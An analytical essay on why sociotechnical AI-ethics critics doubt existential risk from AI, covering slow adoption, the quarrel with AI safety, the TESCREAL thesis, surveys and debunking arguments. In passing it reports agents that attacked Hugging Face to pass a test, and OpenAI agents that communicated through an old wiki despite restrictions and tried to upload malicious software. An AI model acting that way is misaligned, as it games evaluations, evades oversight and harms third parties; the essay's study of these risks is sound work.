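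In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, objects to an earlier step in the argument for superintelligence. Grba writes that Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world but not how it would come to exist. Bostrom's book does discuss several possible routes, though none amounts to a working design. The events of 2026 don't supply one either, because a machine that is very good at mathematics or hacking may still be poor at much else that people do.

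Grba also sees no reason why software built to pursue a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. But the standard argument for existential risk treats power only as a means to other goals, much as the agents at Hugging Face attacked another company to try to pass a test.

### Powerful but slow

A capable technology may still take a long time to change the world. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which transformed society. They reject both utopian and dystopian visions for treating AI as something like a separate species.

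Their argument relies on research into how inventions spread. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the process into stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI tool for editing code. Some people adopt the product early, perhaps to build simple apps, and habits and organisations adapt to it only later. He adds that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful.

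In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan said he expected the changes to take decades because there are many bottlenecks between better AI and its effects. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, recalled sitting in a conference room in 2017 with a man, now famous in Silicon Valley, who pointed at a green field and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months.

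Narayanan also told Mounk that "we're not AI skeptics". He called existential threats a valid thing to worry about and said he was glad people were researching them. He therefore disagrees with critics who refuse to discuss the question, though some of them might welcome his conclusions about speed.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how sceptical the "normal technology" view is. It suggests that "normal" is the wrong word if, within a few decades, AI gradually becomes able to replace people in much of what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

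Slow change also does not rule out gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to happen step by step. Several decades would give people more time to notice that they were losing influence and to resist, but the process does not need to be fast.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to AI safety on 14 September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, after the attack on Hugging Face and further discoveries about OpenAI's agents. Some of the agents had used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and some had tried to upload malicious software to a public repository. In its subtitle, the essay offers "a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities". The essay gives critics who share Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about rapid change an example of how to take such incidents seriously.

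The events of 2026 do not refute the claim that adoption is slow. AI can spread unusually fast in a software company, because the staff already work on computers and can often test code with little effort. Anthropic's figure for its own code is therefore a poor guide to adoption in hospitals or courts.

The evidence has not dispelled doubts about reliability either. In February 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan announced a paper that aimed to measure the "capability-reliability gap" in AI agents, the difference between what an agent can do and what it does consistently. An agent that succeeds at nine tasks in ten would look impressive in a demonstration, but if each success were independent, it would complete a chain of ten such tasks only about 35 per cent of the time.

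These limits delay AI's benefits more than its harms. A hospital has to retrain its staff, satisfy regulators and check the results before a new model helps patients. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have to wait for any of this, because they weren't a product that a customer had adopted. Reliability also matters less to an attacker, who can keep trying after failures. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect the economy to transform slowly, but a weaker reason to expect that nothing will go badly wrong in the meantime.

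### Faulty machines in important places

Perrow's theory of accidents applies even when the parts of a system have no intelligence, like the valve that stuck at Three Mile Island. Organisations can create a complex, tightly coupled system by connecting mediocre AI models to one another and to critical equipment.

A low opinion of AI may even be a reason to expect more accidents. Bender cites a survey by Raji and colleagues of documented AI failures. Some systems were given impossible tasks, and others were badly engineered or met situations their designers had not anticipated. Sellers sometimes made matters worse by exaggerating what their products could do. If customers believe them and give such systems important work, as Bender fears, they create the conditions that worried Perrow. Slow adoption would delay those accidents but not prevent them.

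Doubts about capability weaken the case for an AI takeover and for gradual disempowerment, since both require very capable AI. But most of the harms in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario don't require superintelligence, so a critic who rejects every forecast of superintelligence still needs another reason to think these harms could not add up to an irreversible collapse.

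## How much comes from the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety?

People judge a claim partly by who makes it, and many AI ethics researchers heard the claim that AI might end humanity from people they were already competing with for funding, jobs and influence over governments. If that competition explains why sociotechnical critics stop short of existential conclusions, their doubts are weaker evidence about AI than they seem.

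### From Google to the pause letter

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a draft paper she had co-written. The paper, known as "stochastic parrots", warned about the risks of ever larger language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023), Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders take her side and treat her departure as a sign that AI companies were removing their own safeguards.

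That dispute set ethics researchers against their employer and did not involve extinction. The safety community became the opponent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. The letter cited the "stochastic parrots" paper as evidence of AI's risks, but the researchers who wrote that paper were among the letter's critics. According to Bristow and colleagues, critics thought the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks and disregarded harm the industry was already causing.

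The tone soon worsened. Bristow and colleagues cite a July 2023 post by Bender, who called talk of a "schism" ahistorical in the title and suggested that AI would probably not hurt elites until it had hurt everybody else. When Bristow and colleagues published their own guide to the dispute in 2024, they withheld several references and thanked their helpers without naming them because the subject was so sensitive.

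By September 2026, around the time Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, politicians in Washington and London were proposing to ban superintelligent AI. Two months later, Gebru was still answering warnings about such AI mainly by asking who profits from the warnings. That question was reasonable in 2023, but by 2026 there was also much more evidence about what AI agents do.

### How a quarrel can change what people believe

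Suppose an AI ethics researcher privately thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that AI will escape human control this century, which most people would find alarming. If she says so in public, her rivals can quote her when they ask a minister for money, so she has a reason to talk only about how speculative the danger is. According to Bristow and colleagues, some people in AI ethics go further and want AI safety researchers to admit that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies whether or not the risk is real, which would mean that even an accurate estimate can do harm.

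If enough researchers keep quiet for this reason, their students hear only confident dismissals and assume that nobody in the field takes the danger seriously. Anyone who doubts the dismissals then believes they are the only one. Bristow and colleagues call this pluralistic ignorance and think it can happen in either camp.

Funding can have a similar effect without anyone hiding an opinion. A sociologist who studies hospital algorithms will struggle to win a grant for research on catastrophic risk, and an engineer who studies deceptive models will struggle to win one for research on racial justice. Each funder hires people who already share its view of the problem, so a field can become more uniform even if none of its members change their minds.

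People also learn about the other side from its opponents. In the caricatures that Bristow and colleagues collected, AI safety is an insular group of privileged men who don't care about harm to minorities, while AI ethics offers insults instead of arguments and dismisses language models as "spicy autocorrect". Someone who believes either description has little reason to read that side's papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, add that this hostility may keep newcomers away and that it crowds out people with mixed or uncertain views.

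### Forums, prizes and grants

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues study how the AI safety community maintains its beliefs. They describe it as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

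They illustrate this with an imagined computer science student. She joins a university club that reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds forums that discuss how to do the most good, and decides on a career in reducing risks from AI. She then takes a job building language models and spends her spare time reading safety papers on the same forums. Her friends, her job and her evidence about AI all come from the same community, so she could lose a great deal by changing her mind about the risk.

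In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, helped this community grow by supporting many of its organisations, researchers and media projects. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community kept growing, and politicians in Europe and America turned to it for advice.

Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety but don't compare it with AI ethics, so their study can't show which community is more closed. University departments also recruit students, advise them on careers and award prizes, but AI safety is more unusual in having built so much of this for itself. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by creating their own intellectual ecosystem, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

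*A genealogy of AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, as Britain, Canada, the European Union and others set up institutes and programmes. Investors have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups. The field no longer depends on a few donors who share a philosophy, though investors who expect a profit may create pressures of their own.

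The same post casts doubt on whether research simply follows grants. Interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, received only about $1 million in grants but 37 times the scientific attention expected for that amount. But grants don't include what AI companies pay their own researchers, so the money may have come from the companies instead.

### Who writes with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures how often the two communities work together. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at 12 computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched only one side's terms. Fewer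 than one paper in ten matched both.

They then analysed collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the sample, and found that 83.1 per cent stayed within one camp. Their separate figures for each side work out to about 47 in every 100 collaborations between two safety researchers, 36 between two ethics researchers and 17 across the camps. If the same people had chosen partners at random, about half of the collaborations would have crossed between camps.

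| Measure | Found | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborations within one camp | 83.1% | About 50% |
| Pairs from opposite camps linked by a chain of at most five collaborations | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest chains between the camps that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |

The separation between the camps is real, but the last row gives little support to Roytburg and Miller's claim that the links between them are extremely fragile. They call the links fragile because they depend on a few well-connected people. Yet when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the dependence was almost as great, which suggests that a few prolific authors would hold this network together however one divided it.

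The figure of 83.1 per cent also hides authors with a mixed record, who made up 51 per cent of those with two or more papers. The published percentages are exactly consistent with a calculation that allowed for only two camps, so it seems either to have left these authors out or to have assigned each of them to a camp. Treating them as a third group could give a very different picture of the field.

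Co-authorship data also can't show why people work apart. An engineer who tests whether models resist attack and a lawyer who studies discrimination in hiring would rarely write a paper together even if they agreed about everything. Roytburg and Miller did not check how often researchers in other neighbouring specialities collaborate, so it is hard to say whether 17 in 100 is low. They acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, not a lack of shared ideas. Their sample leaves out journals, where many STS scholars and sociologists publish, and many of its safety papers take no position on extinction.

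Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety researchers. Both groups studied unreliable benchmarks, models that nobody can explain, and weak governance. But self-improving agents and collusion between agents appeared almost only in safety papers, while the use of algorithms to manage workers and people's inability to appeal against automated decisions appeared almost only in ethics papers. An ethics researcher who reads only papers from her own field's conferences will therefore rarely see the research that the standard argument for existential risk depends on.

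They also found that the two sets of papers had become more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers had moved towards the average ethics paper. One would expect the opposite if the quarrel were steadily driving the fields apart. They caution that the trend may only reflect AI writing tools making everybody's abstracts sound the same.

### Gebru and Torres on eugenics

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a family of overlapping movements whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Several of these movements aim to overcome human limits through technology. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and time,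 and longtermists give great weight to the interests of people in the distant future.

According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the institute Gebru runs, the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Gebru and Torres argue that racism and other attitudes of that movement survive among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. The link has some historical basis, since the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society.

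Anyone who accepts this account has a reason to discount these movements' warnings of extinction before looking at the evidence. But an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. Karl Pearson, a committed eugenicist, developed the standard measure of correlation, and researchers who investigate racial bias in software still use it.

The thesis also groups together people who disagree about what to do. DAIR's page reports Torres's view that effective altruists and effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Perhaps they do, but many effective altruists want to slow AI down, and that difference would matter to a government deciding whose advice to follow. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that sceptics about AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. Defenders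 of effective altruism add that the repugnant thought experiments Torres cites against it are common throughout moral philosophy.

Bristow and colleagues point out that even the thesis's proponents are unsure how many AI developers hold these beliefs. They suggest using the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and the competing conceptions people have of it. A critic could then reject the longtermists' conception of AI safety and still want to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe. The worry is also older than effective altruism and longtermism. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that as machines improve, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer".

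In the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific application, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. This argument doesn't depend on where anyone's ideas came from. If they are right, people have more reason to fear attempts to build AGI. They also complain that researchers try to make AGI safe without seriously asking whether anyone should build it. On that question, they are closer to the politicians who want to ban superintelligence than to the companies developing it.

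### Who gains from talk of AGI?

The AI Now Institute makes a political and economic case that does not rely on eugenics. *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of the institute's *Artificial Power* (2025), calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments", a goal so vague and grand that it takes priority over everything else. For example, Eric Schmidt dismissed AI's harm to the climate because, he said, people won't cooperate to stop climate change anyway, and AGI has a better chance of solving it.

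On this account, the promise of AGI sustains investment in computing power that only a few companies can afford. AI Now compares it to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which failed even by its own standards. The American government spent a billion dollars on that programme, partly from fear that Japan would dominate AI.

AI Now argues that warnings of extinction have much the same effect as promises about AI. It says the warnings make flawed systems seem all-powerful, encourage an arms race with China, and reduce a debate about how society should use AI to whether to speed up or slow down. AI Now even claims that the people most vocal about existential risk "have done as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anyone. OpenAI is a good example, because when it launched in 2015 it described the possible benefits and damage of human-level AI as equally hard to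 imagine.

Critics have a reason to avoid talking about extinction even if they think it possible, because they expect such talk to strengthen AI companies. But a warning can help these companies and still be true, just as burglary is a real risk even though alarm companies profit from fear of it. The effects of such warnings may also have changed since 2025, because a bill to prohibit superintelligence would not strengthen the companies trying to build it.

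The AI Now Institute's account of power contains much of what an argument for gradual disempowerment needs. In the summary of *Artificial Power*, the institute describes a few firms rewriting society's economic foundations, and automated systems that leave people unable to contest decisions made about them. But it stops well short of predicting a permanent loss of control. It says the industry's chosen path "isn't inevitable", and points to court rulings against Google's monopolies and to public opinion turning against technology companies. These are reasonable grounds for hope, but the institute also wants people to fight, and predicting that they will lose would do little to encourage them.

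### The same questions for AI safety

AI safety researchers have interests too. One who concluded that the risk of extinction was negligible would lose the main justification for her work and might lose friends. Schneier and Sanders note that many people warning of doom continue to develop AI at full speed. If they work for AI companies, they may have a financial interest in building AI as well as a reputation that depends on fearing it.

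The critics' resentment over money also had some basis. In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson wrote in a *Science* editorial (excerpted in MediaWell's *AI safety on whose terms?*) that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most advanced models.

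Lazar and Nelson called the technical research agenda that dominated AI safety inadequate. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often blame a failure on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame the institutions in which the system operates. A researcher trained only in the safety approach could miss much of what went wrong when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's investigation focused on the agents, but Diane Vaughan would probably have started with the staff who advised in June that the test could continue.

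It isn't clear that AI ethics and AI safety have different subjects. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that standard, a study of wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition is safety research. They find the definition appealing but at odds with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. The boundary between the communities therefore depends partly on habit, and people could redraw it.

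### Researchers who fit neither camp

Lazar and Nelson concluded that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the "current and potential dangers of advanced AI". They criticised the safety field's methods without dismissing its concern about future systems. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative account of existential risk makes her equally hard to assign to either camp.

Other groups don't fit on a line between AI ethics and AI safety. Schneier and Sanders identify "the warriors", who see AI mainly as a matter of national security and competition with China. Bristow and colleagues add accelerationists, security professionals and open-source developers. They also note that the political left and right each include people who take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismiss it.

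Attempts at reconciliation began before the pause letter. In January 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on bridging near-term and long-term concerns about AI. More recently, researchers founded the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI to bring the communities together. Roytburg and Miller welcome it but observe that its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence", in which people share a conference but talk past one another.

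Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would rather have the two sides work on shared problems, such as unreliable benchmarks, than try to merge their philosophies. That could build trust, but it would do little to resolve the disagreement about extinction. Two suggestions from Bristow and colleagues address that disagreement more directly. One is for people to say publicly when they agree with the other side, which would make it easier for others to concede points. The other is adversarial collaboration, in which opponents identify the assumptions that divide them and work out how to test those assumptions. For instance, before the attack on Hugging Face, two opponents could have written down what an agent would have to do, without instructions, to change either of their minds.

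### Which came first?

The disagreement is older than the quarrel. Before Gebru left Google, Alfred Nordmann had criticised Bostrom's reasoning in 2007, Gebru had challenged Elon Musk about existential risk in 2015, and Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio had rejected the idea that AI could escape control without human decisions in 2017. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) connects today's arguments among responsible-AI researchers to an older philosophical division. Functionalists evaluate a model by what it does, much as they would test any other device, while constructivists think its meaning and values come from how people and institutions use it.

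People with no obvious stake in AI ethics, such as Steven Pinker and the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas, have reached similar conclusions. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the disagreement about whether AI will escape control contributes to the disputes about urgency, money and good faith more than those disputes contribute to it.

So the quarrel probably hardened the critics' doubts, though it did not create them. Someone who thinks a danger is unlikely can still discuss it with people who disagree, but this becomes much harder after deciding that those people are spreading a company's propaganda or a eugenicist's dream. New evidence from them will seem suspect too. This would help explain why arguments about motives so often replace arguments about what AI can do, and why the critics rarely offer estimates between "fantasy" and "likely".

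The evidence for this hardening is still mostly circumstantial, because nobody seems to have tracked the same critics' opinions since before 2023. A simple test would be to ask them anonymously how likely they think a permanent loss of control is, and compare their answers with what they say in public. The quarrel would be a good explanation for the difference if the private estimates were clearly higher, but if they were the same, the quarrel would have changed how the critics argue more than what they believe.

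## Does explaining the critics' view count against it?

If somebody proved that the quarrel with AI safety had turned the critics against extinction claims, it would be a genetic fallacy to conclude that the critics were therefore wrong. The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a belief is true only by where it came from.

How an opinion was formed can still affect how much weight it deserves. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy after remembering that its name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and is a good reason for it, since Owen is usually a boy's name. Someone who assumed that all babies were boys would reach the same conclusion, but he would also reach it about a girl, so nobody could learn anything about the baby from his opinion.

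An explanation counts against a belief if the process it describes would have produced that belief whether or not it was true. Philosophers call this kind of argument debunking. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) uses the word for rejecting what people report by attributing biases to them. Both sides in the AI dispute often do this.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI poses a serious existential risk, and then hears a critic dismiss it. If the critic's training would lead her to dismiss 90 per cent of such risks whether they were serious or not, the reader should stay at 10 per cent. If she would dismiss 90 per cent of the negligible ones but only 45 per cent of the serious ones, the reader should drop to about 5 per cent. The estimate doesn't rise in either case, so debunking the critics removes a reason to feel reassured but gives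 no reason for alarm.

The four explanations of the critics' position don't all count against it equally. A scholar whose methods can't describe extinction will leave it out however likely it is, and one who takes her opinion from her colleagues will be right only if they are. Someone who rejects the idea of a machine takeover because it might excuse a company is judging the effects of believing it, which aren't evidence about whether a takeover could happen. Distrust of forecasts is better grounded, because the failures of past forecasters are a good reason to doubt new ones. That distrust becomes a bias only if no record of successful forecasts would change the critic's mind.

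Many critics probably hold their view partly for good reasons and partly because of bad influences. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that a purely causal account of people's moral beliefs would be misleading if they hold some of those beliefs because they recognised good reasons, and compares this to mathematics. A psychologist could explain a woman's belief that 7 × 8 = 56 by describing her schooling, without mentioning that she can multiply.

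### Explaining both sides

Debunking arguments tend to undermine more than their users intend. Some philosophers try to undermine particular moral beliefs by pointing to their evolutionary origins. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, replies that if such arguments work at all, they threaten our values in general, including the ones the debunker hoped to keep. Similarly, if having a discipline and colleagues were enough to discredit someone's view of AI, every expert's view would be discredited.

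The sociologist David Bloor's symmetry principle guards against using such arguments selectively by requiring scholars to explain true and false beliefs with the same kinds of cause. For example, eighteenth-century chemists disagreed about whether burning things released a substance called phlogiston or combined with oxygen. A historian who follows Bloor can't explain belief in phlogiston by careers and stubbornness and then explain belief in oxygen just by saying that oxygen exists, because chemists on both sides had careers. The principle is a rule for explaining beliefs, so a historian can follow it and still think that the chemists who believed in oxygen were right.

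Fear of extinction from AI has social causes as well. Grants, jobs and friendships tie many researchers to the AI safety community, and fiction has made a rebellious machine easier to picture than a slow loss of bargaining power. A person with that background might expect an AI takeover even if one were impossible. If these causes don't refute the fear, a similar explanation of sociologists' doubts doesn't refute those doubts either.

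Oldenburg and Papyshev treat the groups almost symmetrically. They put the same questions to a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a manifesto by the technology investor Marc Andreessen, and the research philosophy of DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute. They asked, for example, who would win or lose in the future each text described and how much people could still change it. They write that all three narratives present technology's path as predetermined, which fits poorly with their report that DAIR thinks people can reshape AI or refuse it. Because the study uses only one text for each group, it can compare public positions but can't explain why anybody holds them.

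Writers more often explain only their opponents' views. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the language of existential risk grew out of "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. Either may be right. But to explain both sides, Karanam would also need to say why misuse seems the natural thing to worry about, and Field would need to ask whether people who join the safety community learn its vocabulary and its conclusions together. Karanam's colleagues supply part of what is missing when they point out that AI researchers who worry mainly about misuse place the problem with users and leave out the technology and its makers.

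### What each explanation predicts

All four explanations account for why critics reject extinction claims about AI, so the rejection can't help anyone choose between them. But they make different predictions about what else the critics believe.

| Explanation | What else critics should believe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale ceiling | Other extinction claims, such as those about engineered pandemics, are unfounded too | They accept those claims and reject only the one about AI |
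| Human responsibility | A disaster is credible if someone is to blame, such as a reckless company | They reject an equally large disaster that has a culprit |
| Distrust of forecasts | Promises that AI will end disease or poverty are as doubtful as the warnings | They doubt the warnings but believe the promises |
| Quarrel with AI safety | Whatever their allies believe, with changes of mind after changes of job | People with no tie to either side doubt extinction just as much |

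Scholars who use sociotechnical methods have already written about nuclear war and the collapse of ice sheets, which counts against a fixed ceiling, though few of them discuss extinction. Heidy Khlaaf is willing to imagine a runaway AI built by a negligent company, as the second row predicts. Gebru scorns the promised machine god as much as the threatening one, which fits the third row. Co-authors tend to come from the same camp, which fits the fourth row but doesn't show whether the camp or the opinion came first.

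Most real statements fit several rows, so better tests would use cases where the explanations predict different responses. An asteroid strike involves no culprit, no technology forecast, and no dispute between AI ethics and AI safety, so a critic who refused to believe that even a very large asteroid could end humanity would probably have a scale ceiling. A superintelligence built by a named, reckless company would separate two of the other explanations, because someone who cares mostly about responsibility could accept that scenario, while someone who distrusts forecasts would not.

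### Three surveys of other people

In three studies, researchers asked people with some relevant expertise what they think about AI risk and why. None specifically sampled sociotechnical theorists, so the studies offer only indirect evidence about the critics.

The largest survey comes from University College London, and its co-authors include Jack Stilgoe, the STS scholar who objects to building regulation around a "future fantasy". For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers. They sent the emails in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk. They call this a "corrective" to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative dangers.

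The figure looks less striking beside the others. The most common worry, malicious use, reached only 10.6 per cent. Bias came to 4.5 per cent and environmental harm to 1.3 per cent, but these low figures don't mean that AI researchers consider those problems imaginary. Another 4.0 per cent named alignment and control, and 1.0 per cent named disempowerment. Some answers had more than one label, so at most 8.4 per cent were most worried about some form of losing control.

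A person's top worry is also weak evidence of the probabilities they assign. Someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,778 AI researchers for probabilities, and Field reports that roughly 40 per cent of them put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this survey came from an organisation focused on existential risk and treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. But the two sets of results are compatible, because the surveys asked different questions.

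Both also depend on who replied. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said she had ignored her invitation to the survey of probabilities and suspected that people "keen to have their voices heard" were more likely to answer. Her suspicion applies equally to the London survey, which had a 7.6 per cent response rate.

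One of its results bears on the table of predictions. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5 per cent against 1 per cent), and much less likely to worry most about hype (2 per cent against 10 per cent). They were also more eager to develop AI quickly, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that they saw more benefits than risks overall. So belief in very powerful AI goes with both high hopes and fear of extinction, roughly as one would expect if doubts about forecasts explain the sceptics' views. The sample included some social scientists who study AI, but the paper doesn't report their answers separately.

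Field's survey is much smaller. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 answered. A Cambridge fellowship that trains AI safety researchers paid for the work, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from that fellowship.

He asked how well respondents knew several ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the technical name for the standard argument's premise that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather power and avoid being switched off. Of the respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (According to the paper's abstract, just 21 per cent had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Among people familiar with scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed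 that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

Field concludes that some scepticism may reflect ignorance of the research more than disagreement with it. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field had respondents read one of four short passages, three of them warnings and one an ordinary news story about AI, and their opinions hardly moved. That result doesn't support his explanation, though a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for knowing a field.

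Views did vary with affiliation, as we would expect from the quarrel. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among other academics and 3.57 in industry. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven took part. People who fear catastrophe are also more likely to become safety researchers.

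A few of Field's respondents did sound like sociotechnical critics. When he asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered that people trace it to rogue AI, "not slow structural harms to society that accumulate". This respondent had in mind a catastrophe that doesn't require rogue AI. Another thought the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

The Forecasting Research Institute studied fewer people in more depth. In April and May 2023, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics argue for eight weeks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried experts. The median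 sceptic spent 80 hours on the project.

| | Sceptical group (median) | Worried group (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| A severe outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

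Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and both expected powerful AI this century, so neither misunderstanding nor doubt about powerful AI explains the gap. The study counted a catastrophe as existential only if humanity died out or stayed tiny or very poor for a million years. It would not have counted a world in which billions of people lived comfortably under machines they couldn't remove. Including such a world might have narrowed or widened the gap.

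The sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. That counts in their favour on the debunking test, because they would believe something different if the facts were different. One of the best questions the participants found was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between them. The attack on Hugging Face has since provided similar evidence, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

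In both groups, whether someone's peers changed their minds was a strong predictor of whether that person would too. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people treat a change of mind among trusted colleagues as a sign of important new information. If so, people can have a good reason for sharing their group's views. But when scholars rely on one another's judgement, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be. This applies to sociology departments as much as to AI safety forums.

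The small shifts don't prove that either group was unusually stubborn. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

### Whom to believe about what

A layperson can't check most of this and has to rely on experts. Deciding whether to trust sociotechnical critics in general doesn't help much, because "Will AI end humanity?" contains several questions and no single discipline studies all of them.

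| Question | What sociotechnical scholars can offer | Who else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| How could an AI company's safeguards fail? | A great deal, from studies of rushed work and ignored warnings | Engineers who know the system, and auditors with access to the company |
| How would governments, workers and the public respond? | A great deal, from past technologies | Political scientists, economists and lawyers |
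| Why do people believe a forecast? | A great deal, including who gains from it | Statisticians who can check the forecaster's record |
| What will future AI be able to do? | Some protection against exaggerated claims | AI researchers, independent testers and forecasters |
| Could a disaster kill everyone? | Little | Epidemiologists, microbiologists, and nuclear and climate scientists |
| Could the survivors recover? | Something about how institutions re-form | Historians, archaeologists and experts on farming |

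Critics often combine claims from different rows in one sentence. "These companies exaggerate what their models can do, so the models will never threaten us" starts with a claim about how companies behave, on which an STS scholar may be the best available guide. It ends with a claim about future machines, on which her opinion deserves no more weight than any other well-informed outsider's. An engineer who says that governments will never agree to slow down is likewise making a claim outside engineering expertise.

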